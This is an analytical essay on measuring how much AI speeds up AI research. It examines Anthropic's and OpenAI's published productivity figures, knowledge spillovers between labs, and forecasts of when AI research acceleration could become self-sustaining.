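
Most of the published figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how AI is speeding up the company's work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

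| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Code records |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) | Code records |
| Speedup on a training-code task | About 3x (May 2025) | About 52x (April 2026) | Timed runs |
| Output with Claude, compared with no AI | – | About 4x (March 2026) | Estimates by 130 research staff |
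| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model acting as judge |
| Claude's next research step beats the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model acting as judge |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

The training-code task is the cleanest of these measures. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The task stays the same, so Anthropic can compare one model with the next. But the company warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speedup, since the result depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement.

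Anthropic also thinks the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if every line were useful, research would not move eight times faster. Suppose programming takes 30 percent of a project's time, and AI makes the programming eight times faster. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or 74 percent, of the original time, so it moves only 1.4 times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

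The staff estimate covers more of the research process, but it asks people to imagine how much they would have done without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, likewise points to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do.)

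The figures that depend on Claude as a judge need even more care. To compare research steps, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked several models what they would do next. The judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent is therefore no evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 percent is more informative, provided the judge didn't favour newer models for some other reason, such as a style closer to its own.

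In one experiment, Anthropic measured research results directly. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision without losing too much of the strong model's performance. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 percent of the lost performance in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a strong result on a research task may add little to a lab's algorithmic efficiency.

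### The test for a doubling of progress

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The cards include a test of whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, is based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The doubling counts only if it lasts and AI caused it.

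Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes this index from the public one. For the Claude Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it.

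At the old pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. A lab whose pace had doubled would also be 5.8 points above the line after five months, so a single high score could reflect either a one-off jump or a lasting change in pace. Anthropic therefore also calculates a slope ratio, the pace of its recent gains divided by the earlier pace. Opus 4.7 did not affect this ratio directly, because Mythos Preview came out earlier and scored higher.

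A slope ratio of 2 would not by itself meet the threshold, because AECI measures capability, which rises with compute as well as with better methods. Suppose a lab's index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28. Of the extra 14 points, 5 come from faster growth in training compute, 3 from additional researchers, 2 from methods that other labs published and 4 from AI assistance. The pace has doubled, but AI assistance has added only 4 points to the original 14, an increase of 29 percent.

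Anthropic can estimate the contribution of compute by training models of several sizes with the same recipe, much as outsiders did with Meta's Llama models. The other three contributions are harder to separate because a lab tends to get more staff, more chips for experiments and better AI tools at the same time.

The assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, an internal measure called CoBench, broader metrics of acceleration, the AECI trajectory and tests by METR. The attribution to AI is therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, of which the slope ratio is only one.

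So far, Anthropic has judged that its models fall short of the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. On 1 September it described Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate research as in line with current trends, and METR's findings were consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, did not cross the threshold either.

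A model that is "in line with current trends" could still be part of a near-doubling in the pace of progress, because the trends themselves have changed. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven, which makes progress on that measure 1.75 times as fast. Compute and new training methods may explain most of the change.

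A gradual acceleration is also easy to miss. If the pace rises by 10 percent with each of eight successive models, it more than doubles, but no single model stands out much from the one before. METR raised a related objection to the February risk report, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

### Borrowed ideas inside the model

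Even if Anthropic showed that AI had doubled its research speed, some of the gains might have come from outside the company, because Claude's training data includes a large part of the spillover pool. According to Anthropic, the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and the models' knowledge extends to June 2026. When Claude suggests a faster way to train a network, the idea may come from a university paper or a technique that DeepSeek published. Anthropic would then record the gain as due to Claude, although the idea came from elsewhere.

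The same could be true of the training-code task. A newer version of Claude has had the chance to learn from more recent work on fast training code, so part of the rise from 3x to 52x may come from research done outside Anthropic, though the timings don't show how much.

In the spillover equation, an AI assistant that knows the research literature increases the share of existing outside research that a lab can use. If Claude lets Anthropic use 50% more outside research, Anthropic's efficiency rises by a third, the same gain that the recruits brought in the hypothetical Meta example. Anthropic would not have had this gain without Claude, so it is attributable to AI, but it also comes from research done elsewhere. An analyst who splits the residual into "AI" and "spillovers" would have to count the gain under both headings or choose one.

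### Claude at other labs

Claude also affects research outside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5 percent of public code submissions on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Only some of the programmers behind them build AI models. But when an engineer at a rival lab pays for Claude and saves a week of work, the rival's productivity residual rises. The gain comes from buying a product for less than its full value, which Griliches separated from true knowledge spillovers.

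Anthropic may have limited this effect. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 describes "frontier LLM development safeguards" that hand work over to an Opus model. To the extent these apply to other labs' engineers, rivals get less help from Anthropic's strongest model than its own staff do. Rivals still get some help, and most have their own tools. For example, Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code.

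This undermines estimates of AI's effect on research that compare Anthropic with labs that use less AI. Suppose three labs of equal size have the same coefficients as before, 0.3 for their own research and 0.7 for the pool, and AI doubles the amount of research a lab can do.

| Who uses AI | Extra efficiency at Anthropic | Extra efficiency at each rival | Anthropic relative to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
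| Anthropic alone | 1.23x | 1.33x | 0.93x |
| All three labs | 2x | 2x | 1x |

If only Anthropic uses AI, each rival's pool grows from two units of research to three, and the rivals gain slightly more than Anthropic does, so a comparison between labs makes AI look harmful to the lab that uses it. If all three labs use AI, their efficiency doubles, but the comparison shows no effect. Tracking one lab over time doesn't solve this either, because of the reflection problem.

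### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's data have many of the same limits, though they focus more on how much its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Before June, total agent time had been less than human time. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top 10 percent of users were using more than $7,000.

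It isn't clear how to count all this work in a productivity residual. Suppose OpenAI's efficiency doubles in a year in which its research staff grows by 20 percent (both figures are invented). If the analyst counts only people, the naive method gives a return to research of ln 2 / ln 1.2, or 3.8. If the analyst also counts 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and there were none a year earlier, research input has grown 4.9-fold and the return is 0.4. The first method omits a large input, but the second relies on OpenAI's total, which counts an agent that spends 24 hours on a failed task as three workdays.

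OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But its available compute had also grown significantly, so the company could not attribute the increase to agents alone. Agents' success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

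The choice of boundary matters even inside a single lab. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because of evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These percentages imply that total chip use fell by only about 2 percent, although an analyst who followed only Astra-class models would have concluded that OpenAI had cut its research by more than half.

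Neither company's report includes an estimate of the company's algorithmic efficiency, one of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. They suggest that labs could publish it individually or as an industry total. The total would be less sensitive, because a lab that has fallen behind may not want to reveal its position.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this metric doesn't show why efficiency improved. They mention better algorithms, better data and larger training runs as possible causes, but not methods from other labs. Their other metrics include staff surveys, headcount, the distribution of compute across activities and the share of research spending that goes to compute. None of the 14 metrics tracks where a method came from.

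They also warn that labs may define the same metric differently and that outsiders could struggle to verify figures the labs collect themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises several of the metrics as lagging proxies with no set value at which a lab should act. Anthropic's doubling test has a threshold, but it is of limited use when nobody can reliably attribute the acceleration to a cause. In a note published by METR, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* welcome the data that labs have released and argue that labs could release much more.

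### A record of where methods came from

A lab could separate imported gains from its own by keeping a record of every method it adopts. The record would show who proposed the method, whether that person had learned it at another lab, and whether it had already appeared in a paper or an open model. If Claude proposed it, someone would have to search the literature for earlier versions. The lab would then remove each method from its finished training recipe and measure how much more compute the recipe needed to get the same result.

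A record for a year in which efficiency tripled might look like this:

| Method | Origin | Gain lost when the lab removes it | Share of the total gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network design | A rival's paper | 1.5x | 37% |
| New training schedule | The lab's own research | 1.4x | 31% |
| Better reinforcement learning | A published method that the lab improved | 1.25x | 20% |
| New training problems | An outside supplier | 1.14x | 12% |

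In this invented example, the lab's own research contributed between 1.4x and 1.75x, depending on how much credit it gets for improving the published method. Without this breakdown, its managers might have attributed the whole tripling to their staff.

The gains would rarely multiply so neatly, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they removed components from small transformers. A lab could deal with this by adding the methods in many orders and averaging each one's contribution, as Mertens and colleagues did for the factors in their regression. Four methods have only 16 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so the lab would have to test a sample. It would also need to repeat the tests at several scales, since some methods help more in larger training runs.

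Removing a method shows how much it contributes now, but not what the lab would have done without the outside source. If its own researchers would have found the rival's network design four months later, the 1.5x counts as an import only for those four months. The record should therefore include what the lab's staff were already working on when the paper appeared. It should also include the compute they used to test the borrowed method, which was considerable in DeepSeek's case.

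Measuring Claude's contribution requires a different test. Chan and colleagues suggest randomised trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. A lab could also randomly assign some real projects to use an older version of Claude for a few months. Both groups would have the same colleagues, chips and access to outside papers, so a difference in their results would come from the newer model. Ideas would still pass between the groups, which would make the newer model's effect look smaller than it was.

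Such a trial would also miss what Claude does for other labs, and what Anthropic later gains from their discoveries. Tracing a method from one lab to the next would require comparing several labs' records, which the labs are unlikely to show each other. But Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of their metrics, and labs could report where their methods came from through the same channel.

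## A self-improvement forecast that combines field and lab data

Without such records, forecasters have to combine whatever figures are public. Cunningham and colleagues did this in the September 2026 version of their paper on whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They tentatively conclude that it doesn't yet. That conclusion depends on a return to research that they calculated from the whole field's efficiency and partly from the growth of a few labs.

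### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In their definition, acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities on their own, even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI systems doing the research improved.

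The mechanism is a loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra research finds better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. If the product is 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and the total never exceeds 2 percent. If the product is 1.2, each round of gains is larger than the last.

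The return to research is the λ/β of Jones's law of motion, which the paper writes in a more general form:

return to research = ε_R / (1 − ε_A)

Here ε_R is the percentage rise in the pace of discovery from 1 percent more research effort, and ε_A is the percentage rise from a 1 percent higher level of efficiency. If both are 0.5, the return is 1, but if ε_R is 0.5 and ε_A is zero, the return is 0.5.

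Cunningham and colleagues call ε_A the "direct spillover". It measures how much past ideas help researchers find later ones, and it can be negative if the easy ideas are gone. The term is easy to confuse with a spillover between labs, where one lab learns from a rival, which is the pool coefficient c in the earlier equation for one lab's efficiency. A lab with no rivals would still have a direct spillover, because its researchers build on their own earlier work.

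The paper's model has one level of efficiency and one research effort, so it has no term for learning between labs. It doesn't need one for the whole industry, because the total already includes every lab's research. But for a single lab, the model omits rivals' research.

### How the threshold comes to 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they find that the index rises by 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they also use 6.5 for how much capability responds to efficiency. The evidence that some algorithms help more at larger scales suggests this assumption is only roughly true.

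For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency triples every year, according to the 2024 study of published models. Research effort is an average of several inputs, weighted by what labs spend on each:

growth of research effort = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

L stands for researchers, E for the compute used in experiments and K for the compute used to run AI systems that do research. For each input, S is its share of spending and g is its growth rate. Spending shares are reasonable weights if labs keep costs down, since a lab would then spend more on the inputs that contribute more.

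Staff at frontier labs have grown 2x to 3x a year, and the world's total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year. The economists round both to 3x and ignore K, which was probably small until recently. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The rounding makes little difference. If staff double every year and account for a third of spending, and compute for experiments grows 3.3x a year and accounts for the rest, research effort grows 2.8x a year and the return is 1.07.

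The economists have almost no direct evidence for the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it must be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15 percent. This is because a lab needs about 15 percent more efficiency to gain one point, and that point must then produce at least another 15 percent.

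(These percentages are changes in logarithms. An increase of 0.15 is 17 percent in ordinary terms, and the gap widens for larger numbers.)

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not clearly above zero, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A rise from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

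The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. The surveyed uplift is likely an overestimate and, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, labour is only part of research. If researchers account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which works out to 3 percent per point.

An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points brought the uplift to 1.5x and the next eight brought it to 4x. Each of the later points then added 12 percent, though the average across all sixteen is still 9 percent. The economists think the response has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

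They also suggest estimating the response as γ × S_K, where γ is the proportional gain in the effective AI workforce from one more ECI point and S_K is the share of a lab's research budget spent on running AI researchers. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, a lab would have to spend 51 percent of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. But the studies are out of date, and labs don't publish S_K.

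An experiment by METR suggests that simply running more AI researchers has limited value for now. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this part of the loop in more detail. In its model, better technology yields more AI research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The remaining human tasks can still delay the rest. The model represents a single profit-maximizing developer and leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute.

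In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15 percent threshold call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

### Whose research is in the return?

The return of 1 is based on three figures that cover different groups. The efficiency figure describes models from across the field between 2012 and 2023. The staff figure describes a few frontier labs, mostly after 2022, and the chip figure covers chips worldwide, including those used to serve customers.

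If research effort grew at the same rate at the labs and in the rest of the field, the ratio is a sound estimate of the industry return despite mixing field and lab data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that lab-only measures leave out outside research, such as academic work that inspires OpenAI. But academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the labs, so a broader measure of research effort would give a higher return.

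If the whole field's research effort only doubled each year, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, barely above the rough estimate of 9 percent. Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to discount outside research: academics often can't show that their methods work at the scale of frontier models.

Their own calculation for language models also combines lab-level and field-level data. They estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7x a year and its staff about 2.3x, and they give compute two-thirds of the weight, which implies that research effort grew 3.2x a year. They divide this into a field-wide efficiency gain of 3x, which gives a return of 0.96. This is close to the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, but the two calculations share an efficiency estimate and similar input data, so they are not independent evidence.

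The threshold is sensitive to several of these choices:

| Assumption | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| The field's research only doubles each year | 1.6 | 10% |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| AI research compute is 5% of spending and grows 100-fold in a year | 0.86 | 18% |

Epoch AI's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 10x a year, would put the threshold below the 9 percent and reverse the conclusion. But 10x doesn't fit well with the other figures. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year. If efficiency also grew 10x and each unit of log effective compute added 6.5 points, the ECI would rise by about 25 points a year. The line Anthropic fitted to its own version of the index rises by 13.6 points a year. If efficiency grew 3x instead, the ECI would rise by 16 to 18 points, which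 is much closer.

The last row reflects OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. The 5 percent share in the table is invented. Dividing one growth rate by the other is unreliable after such a jump, because the method assumes steady growth and the new research may not have produced its discoveries yet.

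### What one lab would need

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold using Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so under their model, Anthropic would meet the threshold if adopting the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

This applies the industry return to one company. If Anthropic does 15 percent more research and nobody else does, its efficiency rises by 15 percent only if its own return is 1. With the illustrative own return used earlier, 0.3, it rises by less than 5 percent. The threshold for a lab acting alone is

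1 / (0.3 × 6.5) = 0.51

or 51 percent more research effort per ECI point (67 percent in ordinary terms). On this assumption, a lab that had just reached the published threshold would be less than a third of the way to sustaining its own acceleration.

The difference comes from which outside inputs an analyst holds fixed. For the industry, these are people, chips and data, and for a single lab they also include other labs' research. A lab may well keep accelerating while its rivals' research grows, but in that case its own feedback loop is not sustaining the acceleration.

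A defender of the 15 percent could reply that the leader's gains don't stay at the leader. Rivals learn its methods, build better models, use those models in their own research and make discoveries that the leader can copy. With three labs of equal size, an own return of 0.3 and a pool coefficient of 0.7, the threshold depends on how strongly the rivals' research responds to better AI:

| Response of rivals' research to their own AI | Threshold for the leader |
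|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Half as strong as the leader's | 23% |
| As strong as the leader's | 15% |

This is a good reply if the question is whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate. It doesn't help a lab that plans to pull ahead in secret, because the lower thresholds apply only if its rivals speed up too. The gains also take time to spread between labs, so the loop could run slowly even if it sustains itself.

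A lab's size matters as well. The 51 percent comes from an equation in which the pool contains only other labs' research. In Griliches's version, the pool includes the lab's own research, so a lab that does most of the industry's research supplies most of its own pool. Its return when it acts alone is then 0.3 + 0.7 × its share of all research:

| Lab's share of all research | Return when it acts alone | Threshold |
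|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 42% |
| One third | 0.53 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 18% |

A lab that accelerates would also increase its share, which would lower its threshold further. However, the formula assumes that a lab benefits as much from 80 units of its own research as from 80 units spread over several labs. Researchers at one company may be more likely to pursue the same ideas.

A lab that expands alone also has a financial advantage. Better models bring in revenue, which the lab can spend on chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues note that their model of this loop can describe either a whole economy or one company. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, and it can hire its rivals' researchers. If all the labs do this at once, they mainly bid up chip prices and salaries until suppliers can build more chips and universities can train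 more researchers. An industry estimate could therefore understate how quickly one lab can expand, while overstating what the lab gains from each unit of research.

### A panel of four labs

Estimating an own return would require data on individual labs over several years. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled such data to study a different question, whether labs can replace research compute with research labour. If they can't, millions of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips for their experiments.

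The panel covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the listed periods add up to only 25. For each observation, the study estimates the lab's number of employees, their average pay, the price of compute and the amount of research compute.

The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to staff over the decade. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly labs responded by using more compute per employee. If σ is 2 and staff become twice as expensive relative to compute, labs use four times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, they don't change the mix. Values above 1 mean staff and compute are substitutes, and values below 1 mean a shortage of either eventually holds research back.

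Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. Their baseline counts research compute in FLOP. The alternative counts how many experiments at the scale of a frontier model that compute could pay for, since an experiment on a small model may not show what works in a large one. The results point in opposite directions:

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
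| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness checks qualitatively similar. That is true of the second column, but in the first, calculating prices differently moves σ below 1, which reverses the baseline's conclusion.

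With σ above 1, a lab that fully automated its research could accelerate without more compute, provided that ideas did not become harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, the same acceleration would require the direct spillover ε_A to exceed 1 on its own. But if ε_A exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could already have caused an explosion in progress without any AI, which the study describes as fairly implausible.

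The data are weakest where the two versions differ. The study has no yearly figures for research compute, so it assumes, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This fixes the number of possible frontier experiments at the same value for all labs in all years. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps to explain why the equation fits so well (an R² of 0.98). Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

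The staff figures include employees who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu point out that this causes no bias if researchers stayed a constant fraction of staff. That seems doubtful for OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT during these years.

The panel's model makes each lab's progress depend only on its own efficiency, compute and staff, with no term for other labs' research. This omission does not directly distort σ, because the study infers σ from how labs divided their spending and never uses their actual progress. But learning from rivals could affect how labs divide their spending. A lab that borrows many ideas needs compute to test them, as DeepSeek did, but fewer people to come up with ideas. If labs borrowed more in some years than in others, their mix of compute and staff would change for reasons unrelated to prices.

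Outside research could also ease a shortage of compute. When a rival publishes the result of a large experiment, a lab that reads it can skip that experiment, but the lab's recorded compute does not increase. A lab might therefore be less limited by its own chips than the second column suggests, at least while its rivals keep publishing.

The panel can't provide an own return either, because it contains no measure of each lab's efficiency. A researcher would have to add that measure and the size of each lab's spillover pool. Even then, there would be only 27 observations, and nearly all the variables grew at the same time, so their effects would be hard to separate.

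### If AI does all the research

Forecasts of full automation depend even more on the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if the return is above 1.

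They take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who also measured research effort by counting papers in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of the return are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

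Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan, Winter and colleagues start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Under full automation, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before (2^(1.01 − 1.40) ≈ 0.76). The pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back.

They list several reasons the true return could differ from their estimates, including the effects of larger training runs and of improvements made after initial training. They also note that the estimates use training efficiency, although the efficiency of running models more directly determines how many AI systems a lab can use as researchers.

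Counting papers without including neighbouring fields biases the estimated return unless research in those fields grows at the same rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues make this point about research fields, but it also applies to individual labs. They estimate that one developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the return they use comes from entire research fields.

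Suppose one lab automates its research while its rivals' research stays constant, and only 30 percent of the return comes from a lab's own work. The relevant λ is then 0.42 instead of 1.40. After a first doubling in 4.5 months, the second takes 6.8 months instead of 3.4, and each later one takes longer still. The lab could still leap ahead at first, because it would suddenly have far more researchers, but its progress would then slow.

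The industry return is appropriate if all the labs automate at about the same time and keep learning from one another. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the whole economy, including research on chips. In their model, growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, provided the remaining human tasks do not become bottlenecks.

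Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research doesn't show that the company has passed that point. The 13 percent applies to tasks that AI performs instead of people, in every sector of the economy at once, while Anthropic's figure describes supervised work at one lab.
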